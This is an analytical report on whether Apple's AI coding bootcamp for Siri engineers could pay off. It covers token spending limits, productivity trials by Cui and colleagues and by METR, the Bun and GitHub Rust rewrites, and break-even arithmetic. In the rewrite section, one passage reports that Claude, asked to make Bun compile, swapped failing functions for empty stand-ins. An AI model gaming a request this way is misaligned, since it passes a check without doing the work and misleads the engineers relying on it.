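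Even a generous estimate of the savings from the October cut is small by Apple's standards. If 10,000 engineers had each spent $300 every working day, the cut would save $230 million a year, or about 0.3% of Apple's $75.5 billion in operating expenses for fiscal 2026. The number of engineers is invented, and the level of spending is surely too high. Research and development costs alone rose 32% that year, which Apple attributed to infrastructure and AI. The dollar figures may not match what Apple pays its suppliers. If Apple runs Claude on its own servers, as Gurman said, the limits could partly reflect an internal price.

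Other companies set much tighter limits. Tesla allows staff $200 a week, according to Constantin, who also noted that Accenture had limited Claude to $29 a month. Uber allows each employee a separate $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. The Uber figure is the best supported here, because a company spokesperson gave it to Bloomberg for *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The table converts the limits at Apple, Uber and Tesla to the same 230-day working year (46 five-day weeks).

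| Limit per employee | Per working day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers, before October 2026 | $300 | $69,000 |
| Apple, some engineers, from October 2026 | $200 | $46,000 |
| Apple, some engineering teams, possible | $100 | $23,000 |
| Apple, some teams outside engineering, possible | $25 | $5,750 |
| Uber, for each coding tool | about $78 | $18,000 |
| Tesla | $40 | $9,200 |

After the October cut, an Apple engineer could still spend five times as much as a Tesla employee. An Uber employee who used two coding tools to the limit could spend $36,000, more than Apple's possible $100 limit would allow but less than its $200 limit would.

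Uber's monthly limit lets an engineer spend $600 on one difficult day and little for the rest of the week. Apple's daily limit would stop that engineer at $200, even if total spending for the month was low. Daily limits work well for capping spending by an agent left running by mistake, but they also restrict occasional large jobs, which may be the ones where agents save the most work.

### Whether limits undermine the push to use AI

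Apple lowered these limits while still encouraging employees to use AI more, which Bloomberg called a "balancing act". For most people, the two policies need not conflict. A limit of $200 a day allows about $3,800 a month, at least 19 times the typical cost per developer that Anthropic estimated that spring. Even $25 a day, or about $480 a month, is more than twice the top of Anthropic's estimated range. But the estimate was for one model, and someone who uses a more expensive model or runs several agents at once can spend far more.

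Limits can also correct a fault in how companies promote AI. Because tokens are easier to count than useful work, some employers encouraged staff to use more of them, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". SemiAnalysis described a company where employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do hours of research just to use up tokens. At Salesforce, an engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about a widget that showed each person's spending against a minimum, which in one week was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. The company also set maximum limits, but neither a minimum nor a maximum measures whether the tokens produced useful work.

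When use was open-ended, Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, according to SemiAnalysis, and its technology chief said the company was "back to the drawing board", as PYMNTS recounted in *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget*. Uber has since set a limit, but considers requests to exceed it case by case. Walmart replaced unlimited tokens for its in-house agent with a set number, though a spokesperson said it still wanted employees to use AI to create value. Apple's approach is closer to limiting AI use, as these companies have, than to abandoning it.

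The strain falls mainly on heavy users, who include both engineers who waste tokens and those who get the most from them. If an engineer costs Apple $300,000 a year in pay and benefits (again an invented figure) and works eight hours a day, an hour of their time costs about $163, so another $100 of tokens pays for itself once it saves 37 minutes. A limit that blocks such spending loses money, as does a cheaper model if the engineer has to spend longer correcting its mistakes. Exemptions are supposed to deal with this, but an engineer who must ask a senior executive for another $100 may decide it's less trouble to do the work by hand.

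Nobody has reported whether the October cut covered the Siri team. Its programmers would probably have been less constrained by a $200 limit than the early adopters were, unless they had caught up very quickly. People new to agents tend to run one at a time and check its work closely, and at that pace $200 lasts all day. A $100 limit could start to matter once they gave agents larger jobs, which a course in coding with AI would presumably encourage.

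## Experiments on whether AI tools make software developers faster

Taking up to 200 programmers off their work to learn AI coding tools makes sense only if the tools raise the output of experienced engineers on a large, old codebase. By April 2026, researchers had tested whether AI tools make developers more productive in several randomized controlled trials, which assign people or tasks to conditions by chance. In trials at three companies, developers with an AI tool finished about 26% more tasks. In a trial on mature open-source projects, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools in both cases are now out of date, but the disagreement is still instructive because it came partly from differences in who did the work and what the researchers counted.

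### Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random subset of its developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a programmer typed but could not run tests or work through a task by itself. According to a Korean summary, *(논문 요약) The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, Microsoft's trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Accenture's trial of 320 developers began in July 2023. The Microsoft sample had 1,521 people after Cui and colleagues removed those who weren't developers or had changed organizations. Roughly 3,000 of the 4,867 developers in the combined sample therefore worked at the unnamed manufacturer.

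The researchers counted completed tasks using records such as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that colleagues usually review before they go in. Developers with AI completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 6% to 46%. Results varied across the three experiments, according to the abstract of the published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

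According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the trials, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Random assignment addresses the common problem that keen or capable developers may take up a new tool first, but developers with AI may still have split the same work into more pull requests. Less experienced developers gained more, so the average may overstate the benefit to experienced developers.

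### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a trial to avoid both of these weaknesses. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged ten years of age and more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway, 246 tasks in all, averaging two hours each. For each task the procedure was as follows:

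1. The developer picked a real issue from the project, such as a bug or a missing feature, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long the issue would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip put the issue in the "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" group. (METR randomized 25 early issues differently, and leaving them out barely changed the result.)
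4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted a pull request. If the coin flip had allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool, or none.
5. After making the changes that reviewers asked for, the developer reported the time spent before and after review. METR used the total.

Each issue was defined before it was randomly assigned, so nobody could inflate AI's benefit by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards. Counting lines of code instead would have been misleading. Developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a company using that measure would have recorded a large productivity gain even though the work took longer.

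METR then fitted this equation to the 246 issues:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the issue took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. An ordinary least-squares regression finds the values of α, β and δ that best fit the data. β is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues with the same forecast. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so an increase from 20 to 24 minutes counts the same as an increase from 120 to 144 minutes.

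METR converted β to a percentage by calculating e^β − 1. A β of about 0.174 gives 0.19, or a 19% increase in time. METR (2026) later reported a 95% interval of 2% to 39%, so the trial was only just large enough to rule out zero effect.

Comparing the plain averages would have given a slowdown of 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. The regression uses the forecasts to correct for this difference, which adds no bias because developers made them before they knew which group an issue would fall in. Measuring time from the screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports made almost no difference (25% against 24% on the same issues).

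### Feeling faster while working slower

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by about 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers were wrong about AI's overall effect on their speed, but their forecasts of how long issues would take tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6. They could also tell which tasks suited AI better than others, since it did not slow them down on the issues where they expected it to help most.

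The screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reading the AI's output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. Whatever the cause, employers who ask staff after a course whether AI has made them faster may get sincere but very inaccurate answers.

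Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and they lost more time on the issues they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI's suggestions were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code. Finally, much of what a programmer needs to know about an old project is undocumented, and the models lacked that knowledge.

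Several of these conditions also describe Siri, an old product that many people have worked on. But Becker and colleagues cautioned that the result did not imply that AI tools fail to help most developers. They thought AI might well speed up work on a small new project or an unfamiliar codebase, and that better models could reverse the result even on old projects. The developers in the trial mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These models were more than a year old when The Information reported on the bootcamp.

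### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

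METR distrusts these estimates because more developers refused to take part, as they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This can badly distort the result. Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on each of eight tasks and cuts two others from 20 hours to two. METR's method, which averages proportional changes, would give a saving of about 39% across all ten tasks. If the developer holds back the last two, the trial would include only the other eight, and the measured saving would be 5%.

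Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest tasks, the no-AI group looks faster than it should. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged more people. METR concluded that its estimates were likely a lower bound and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

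The problems did not all bias the results in the same direction. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took, because they did other work while they waited. Some also chose different tasks when they had an agent. If an agent makes it ten times faster to write a feature that hardly anyone needs, most of the time saved has little value.

METR's reporting of its results has also caused confusion. It gave the result for the returning developers as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means they took less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, described that estimate as essentially unchanged from the first trial, which looks like a misreading of the sign. VibecodedThis went further, writing in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that the follow-up never happened.

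The table converts METR's results from changes in time per task to changes in output so they can be compared with the company trials. For example, someone who takes 19% longer on each task finishes 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 times as many tasks in the same hours, a fall of 16%.

| Trial | AI tools | Change in output | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 4,867 company developers | Code completion, from 2022 | +26% | +6% to +46% |
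| Becker and colleagues, 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | −16% | −28% to −2% |
| METR, 10 of the same developers | Late 2025, including agents | +22% | −8% to +61% |
| METR, 47 new developers | Late 2025, including agents | +4% | −8% to +18% |

The third row is the most relevant to a manager deciding on a course in April 2026, because it covers experienced people working on mature projects with roughly current tools. But it is based on ten people, and its interval includes a small loss. The direction of the bias makes a real gain more likely than the interval alone suggests. A manager could reasonably have expected a positive effect on a team like Siri's at that point, but nobody could have reliably estimated its size.

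### What companies measured in 2026

A company can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI and recording what happens. Without random assignment, it can't be sure that AI caused the change, but it can study far more people and track what happens to code after developers write it.

The largest such dataset among recent company studies comes from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026 its panel covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, according to *Vibe Coding*. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI. But the time that colleagues spent on reviews, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. (An incident is a failure in software that people are already using.)

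Bugs per developer could have risen only because each developer was writing more code. That is a less likely explanation for the rise in incidents per pull request, which already accounts for the number of changes, though each change may also have become larger. Teams that adopted AI quickly may also have differed from others in ways that affect quality, such as working in more of a hurry. Faros's numbers therefore don't prove that AI made the code worse, but they are a good reason not to judge a team by how many pull requests it produces.

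Extra review can cancel almost all of a gain in writing speed. In a hypothetical team, each member spends 20 hours a week writing code and six hours reviewing it. If AI lets them write 20% more code per hour, but each piece takes 50% longer to review, every hour of writing creates 32 minutes of review instead of 18. The same 26 hours then divide into about 17 of writing and nine of review, and output rises by about 1%. The same mechanism applies to other teams, and its effect on Siri would be large if careful review of code that handles private messages already takes up much of the team's week.

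Company data also show a gap between felt and measured speed. In the 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, most individuals said AI had boosted their work, while Faros's records showed a steep rise in review time for the same developers. Anthropic's internal study found a large self-assessed gain and a rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day, which *Vibe Coding* rightly treats as a measure of volume. According to VibecodedThis, technical workers in an early 2026 METR survey rated their work as 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable with AI. Such ratings are weak evidence of the size of the gain, because the developers in the 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

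Other company accounts are about whether an agent can be useful at all. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) describes an experiment that began in May 2025 on the core of .NET, a widely used system for running programs. The codebase has millions of lines and gets very close scrutiny, which makes it a better match for Siri than most. Microsoft initially wanted to know whether a cloud-based agent could contribute meaningfully there. An agent can do that without saving time if people spend as long directing and checking it as they would have spent writing the code.

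METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI capabilities had recently been improving roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. These figures come from the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the reasoning. The estimate also measures how quickly models improve, which can double without each engineer's output doubling. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents only make experienced people feel faster.

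### How far the tools have moved

METR also tracks what models can do on their own, using a measure it calls the time horizon. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calculates it from many tasks that skilled people have completed or whose length it has estimated. METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would have grown more than ninefold between March 2025, when most of the work in the first developer trial was under way, and the bootcamp report. In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models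 were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research.

An agent with a horizon of eight hours would still fail at half the tasks of that length, and somebody would have to find out which half. The horizon also doesn't predict how much time a tool would save. But a tool that can attempt jobs nine times as long is very different, and the results from early 2025 are weak evidence about it.

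Two rewrites of existing software in 2026 show what that can look like. Programmers had long regarded rewriting a product from scratch as a terrible idea. In 2000, Joel Spolsky called it the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). A rewrite took a year or more of work and left users with the same product as before.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, his popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code, in 11 days. He had created Bun in a programming language called Zig, and it kept crashing or leaking memory because of mistakes that another language, Rust, catches automatically before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust while he supervised.

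Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the fixes. The first complete version did not compile. The copies fixed about 16,000 compilation errors, then worked through the failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms.

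The job cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. That is $15,000 a day, or 75 times the $200 daily limit that Apple later set for some engineers. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At the hypothetical $300,000 per engineer used earlier, that comes to $900,000. Sumner had an interest in the result because he worked at Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. He also used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, so a Siri engineer on a course that spring would probably not have had access to it.

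The result was good enough for Claude Code to switch to the new Bun in June. The rewrite fixed 128 bugs but also introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and stopped working. The team has since fixed them all. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was less impressed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he recalled that Sumner had started out by rushing into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If Kelley is right, some of the improvement came from replacing code that was already weak.

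GitHub's rewrite was slower but closer to how a large company works. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, through 128 pull requests with automated tests and human review, while still shipping new versions. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

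*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) examines whether headlines exaggerated in crediting the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. The $120,000 excludes the salaries of everyone who reviewed the code or had built the tests. The average pull request contained more than 6,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,600 hours, or 40 full working weeks, to read all 800,000 lines once. Review on that scale has to rely heavily on automated checks.

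### Why a rewrite is easier to check than an assistant

Sumner and GitHub both started with a program that already did what they wanted. The old version's output shows what the new version should do with a given input, so anyone can compare the two as often as they like without asking a person to judge. Bun also had a test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and on one platform it made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner could let 64 agents run day and night because their mistakes could be detected automatically.

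Agents need such checks because they can satisfy an instruction without doing what the engineer meant. When Sumner asked for all the parts of Bun to compile, Claude replaced some functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. That met the request, but the missing functions would have failed their tests later. Even 1.4 million checks did not catch everything. In one of the 19 regressions, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust removed it from the finished product while keeping it in the version that developers test. For some users, this broke a feature that updates a web page as its author edits the code.

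Part of Siri is like Bun in this respect. The old command system defines what should happen when someone sets a timer or calls a contact, so engineers moving those commands to the new foundation could automatically compare the two versions. Agents might greatly speed up that work, and the people who know the old commands best would be well placed to direct them.

The new features have no older version to compare against. If someone asks when their mother's flight lands and there are two bookings in their mail, engineers have to decide whether Siri should pick one, mention both or ask. They then need to find out whether a change to the software made such answers better overall. Suppose an engineer thinks a change has raised a feature's success rate from 80% to 82%. To distinguish this improvement from luck at the usual 95% level, the team would need to judge about 3,000 requests with each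 version, if it used different requests for each. At a minute per answer, judging all 6,000 would take 100 hours. If an agent produced ten such changes a day, judging them would take 1,000 hours.

Testing both versions on the same requests would reduce the number, and a language model could do much of the judging. But models are weaker where answers can't be checked automatically. In METR's November tests, its staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Deciding whether Siri found the right flight is much easier than either task, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, cautions that the recent acceleration it measured in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify. For Siri, the largest gains are therefore in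 the code around the assistant, with smaller gains in getting it to give the right answer.

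## Whether a course of several weeks pays off before a deadline

Even if AI coding agents make experienced engineers faster, a course in using them may not be worth the time. The engineers have to learn more from it than they would have at their desks, and early enough to make up for the weeks away. Evidence on the first condition is thin, as no published experiment seems to have compared the output of engineers sent on a course of several weeks in coding agents with that of engineers who stayed at work. The second condition can mostly be checked with arithmetic, and the result is very different for a June deadline and a September one.

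### What teaching adds

The study most like the bootcamp is *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), which tested the four robot programmers at a small company, AKE Technologies, on two days eight weeks apart. Each programmer did six tasks a day, half with Claude Code and half without AI. On the second day they switched which types of task they did with Claude Code, so everyone did each type both ways. Between the two days, they could use the agent in their normal work however they liked.

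The agent did not make the developers faster or their programs work better, except on one very repetitive task. It ran on a model that fitted on the company's own single-GPU server, so this is weak evidence about the stronger models Apple could use. The developers' work with the agent improved by the second day, especially in following the company's programming standards. But practice may not be the reason, because Fares and Herbold had also changed the setup. On the first day, developers had to call up ready-made instructions for common jobs, but they treated the agent as a chatbot instead. For the second day, the researchers gave the agent automatic access to the programming language's manual, the project's rules and the same task descriptions that the developers received.

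Fares and Herbold recommend that companies train their engineers and plan for a learning curve. Their results also suggest an option that takes less staff time, in which a few engineers prepare a codebase for agents while everyone else keeps working. If that preparation explains much of the improvement, most of the team may not need to spend weeks in training.

Larger studies rarely isolate the effect of teaching. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment at ANZ Bank in which developers trained in GitHub Copilot for two weeks, then finished tasks 42.3% faster with it than without it. Everyone in that comparison had the training, so the result doesn't show how much the training contributed. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an AI tutor on 15 professional developers and scored their prompts before and after, but better prompts don't necessarily lead to earlier delivery.

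Two randomized trials varied the instruction, but neither tested professional developers. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) assigned 58 engineering students to either a 45-minute lesson in prompting or an ordinary lab session. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool but different guidance on working with it.

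Companies' own accounts are mixed. One case study in *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) credits training and shared guidelines with spreading AI through a company. At Siemens, however, most of the 500 software experts in a field study learned about their coding agent from public sources, experimentation, or one another. The London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti surveyed employees in many kinds of job, according to HR Dive. Of those who had received AI training, 93% used AI at work, compared with 57% of the rest. The trained employees also reported saving more time. But people keen on AI are more likely to take a course in it, and employees are poor judges of how much time it saves them.

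### What practice adds

METR's 2025 trial offers some evidence on whether practice helps, because only 44% of its developers had used Cursor before. METR gave the developers basic live training and occasional feedback. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, found no clear improvement over a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor. Developers were slower with AI, and leaving out up to the first eight tasks that each did with it barely changed the slowdown.

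METR's trial had almost no data on developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. The one developer known at publication to have that much was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including them reduces the group's gain to about zero. Fifty hours is little more than one working week, while three weeks of full-time training come to about 120. The trial therefore suggests that a short introduction does little, but it can't show whether a long course would do more.

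Ten of these developers also took part in METR's second trial, which estimated that AI now sped them up instead of slowing them down. By then they had more practice, but also better models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tried to separate these two causes using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and counted commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code.

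For agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code, commits rose by 115% in the first ten weeks, 90% in the next ten and 109% in the ten after that. Demirer and colleagues attribute the late recovery to better models rather than practice. Among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect rose sharply only after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same, showed no late rise.

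This is discouraging for anyone planning a course, since most of the gain seems to come as soon as developers adopt the tool. Still, developers experiment a lot in their first weeks with any new tool, and Demirer and colleagues saw a similar burst of activity after people adopted tools unrelated to AI. As the burst fades, it could hide a gradual gain from practice. GitHub's records also don't show who had lessons.

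*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises another study, by He and colleagues, which found that developers who adopted Cursor worked faster for about two months and then returned to their earlier pace. The code, however, stayed more complex and kept more of the faults that automated checks flag.

*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites evidence that experienced Claude users succeed much more often than newcomers. That may be partly because people who get good results from a tool are more likely to keep using it. In an experiment from August 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services company to work with no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI. They measured the employees' AI expertise beforehand to test whether experts benefit more. They have not posted results, and even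 a strong link between expertise and benefit would not show that a few weeks of teaching can produce that expertise.

### Learning unfamiliar code with an AI's help

Siri's engineers had to learn a new foundation for the assistant while also learning new tools, and heavy use of the tools could make the foundation harder to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code that other programs can use. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and had no obvious interest in the result.

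The experiment's 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding tools, and had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write complete solutions. All participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other code runs. They then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

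The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01). PPC Land reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI, which implies a slightly larger gap. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, possibly because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

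Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find or check errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may partly reflect better programmers. But a course could teach the habit of asking for explanations.

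The experiment can't show whether lessons in using AI work, because nobody in it had any. It also lasted only about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chatbots do, because agents require less thought from the user. If they are right, a Siri engineer who came back from the course and delegated everything to an agent might produce code sooner but be worse at catching mistakes in it.

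### The break-even gain

Suppose an engineer produces one unit of work a week and has N weeks before a deadline. Without a course, the engineer produces N units. A course of c weeks leaves N − c weeks for work. If the engineer then works faster by a fraction g, the total is (N − c)(1 + g). Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even gain:

g = c / (N − c)

The Information's report came out 54 days (nearly 8 weeks) before WWDC. Apple announced on 9 September that iOS 27, which includes Siri AI, would arrive on 14 September, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026). Apple released it that day, 152 days (nearly 22 weeks) after the report. The table covers three possible bootcamp lengths and assumes a full-time course that began at once.

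| Length of course | Break-even gain by WWDC (8 weeks) | Break-even gain by release of iOS 27 (22 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 33% | 10% |
| 3 weeks | 60% | 16% |
| 4 weeks | 100% | 22% |

When exact days are counted instead of rounded weeks, the gain in output needed for a three-week course to pay off rises to 64% for WWDC in June and stays at 16% for September. If the course began two weeks after the report, only three weeks would remain between its end and WWDC, so engineers would have to double their output. They would need a gain of 18% for September.

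A 26% gain, the average in the company trials of an early AI tool, would be enough to break even by September with any of these course lengths, but not by June. But g is the gain over what the same engineers would have done without the course, and they might have started using AI anyway. If they would have become 10% faster by teaching themselves, a three-week course would have to make them 27% faster than they were in April to break even by September (1.10 × 22/19 = 1.27).

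### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that engineers get the full gain in speed as soon as they return from the course. If the gain instead builds up evenly over the eight weeks after a three-week course, the eventual gain has to be 20% to break even by September. To break even by WWDC, only five weeks after the course, the eventual gain would have to be 192%.

The break-even calculation also assumes that engineers do no useful work on Siri during the course. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) recommends workshops or hackathons built into real work, where developers can try the tools and share their experiences. If engineers spent half of a three-week course on useful Siri tasks, the break-even gains would halve, to 30% for June and 8% for September.

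The people who attended may not have been on the release's critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish. Suppose the release is waiting for engineers who are fixing wrong answers, while a colleague has finished a feature three weeks before anyone needs it. That colleague can spend three weeks on a course without delaying the release. Working faster afterwards won't bring it forward either, unless the colleague takes over some of the fixing. For such people, the benefit comes in later work. Over a year, a three-week course makes up for the time it takes if it raises their output by about 6% (3/49) in the remaining 49 weeks.

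Neither date was a final deadline for all the work. For WWDC, Apple needed a convincing demonstration and a first test version, and it may already have settled which features to show by mid-April. More test versions were due every few weeks over the summer, according to OSXDaily's *iOS 27 Announced for iPhone & iPad, with New Siri AI* (2026). A near-final version came out right after Apple's event on 9 September, according to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*. Siri AI launched as a beta in English, with five more languages due in October. Engineers who returned in May could therefore still help with the release.

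Faster coding can also move the delay to review and testing. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of agents such as Claude Code shrank at each step towards finished software. Developers changed 741% more lines of code but made 109% more commits, opened 65% more pull requests and published only 20% more releases. That 20% is slightly above the 16% gain a three-week course needs to pay off by September, and far below the 60% it needs to pay off by June. It is also an average for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, and the effect on releases built up gradually, so a team that started in mid-April would have reached that stage only around the time iOS 27 came out.

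This limit can be strict. Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time spent on a Siri feature, and that the team can't shorten the other 60%. To finish 60% more features in the same time, the team has to cut the time per feature to 62.5% of the original. That leaves 2.5% of the original time for coding, so engineers would have to code 16 times as fast. To finish 16% more features, they would have to code about one and a half times as fast, which is much more plausible.

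### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim now known as Brooks's law. He admitted that it was an outrageous oversimplification, but there are good reasons for it. Newcomers produce little until they have learned the project, and experienced colleagues have to stop working to teach them. Managers have to divide up the work again, and some of it can't be divided at all. Everyone also has more people to coordinate with. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing a team by 10%, from 200 to 220 people, raises the number of pairs by 21%, from 19,900 to 24,090.

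Training existing staff adds nobody to the team, so the argument about coordination mostly doesn't apply. A milder form of it applies if each engineer runs several agents whose changes conflict. Siri's engineers also already knew the product, and learning it is often the slowest part of joining a project.

The argument about lost time applies to a course, and in one respect more strongly than to hiring. A new employee wasn't contributing to the project before, so at first the project mainly loses the time of the people who teach them. When experienced engineers take a course, the project loses their own work, and also their colleagues' work if colleagues who already use agents do the teaching. Outside instructors would avoid that second loss, but they wouldn't know Siri's code and might be less able to teach engineers how to use agents with it.

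## How Shopify, Coinbase and Accenture pressed staff to adopt AI

Employers can avoid losing weeks of work to a course by requiring staff to use AI and learn as they go. Shopify made AI use part of performance reviews and requests for more staff. Coinbase fired engineers who missed a deadline to start using AI coding tools, and Accenture required AI use for promotion to senior roles.

### Shopify

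Shopify makes software for running online shops. In late March 2025 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, sent staff a memo headed "Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify". According to a saved copy of the memo, he posted the full text on X a few days later, saying that someone was already leaking it and that he expected others to present it in bad faith.

Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO* lists Shopify's six demands. Everyone had to use AI, and this applied to executives too. Every project had to use it in the prototype phase. Staff had to share what they learned, performance and peer reviews would cover AI use, and teams had to check whether AI could do a job before hiring someone for it.

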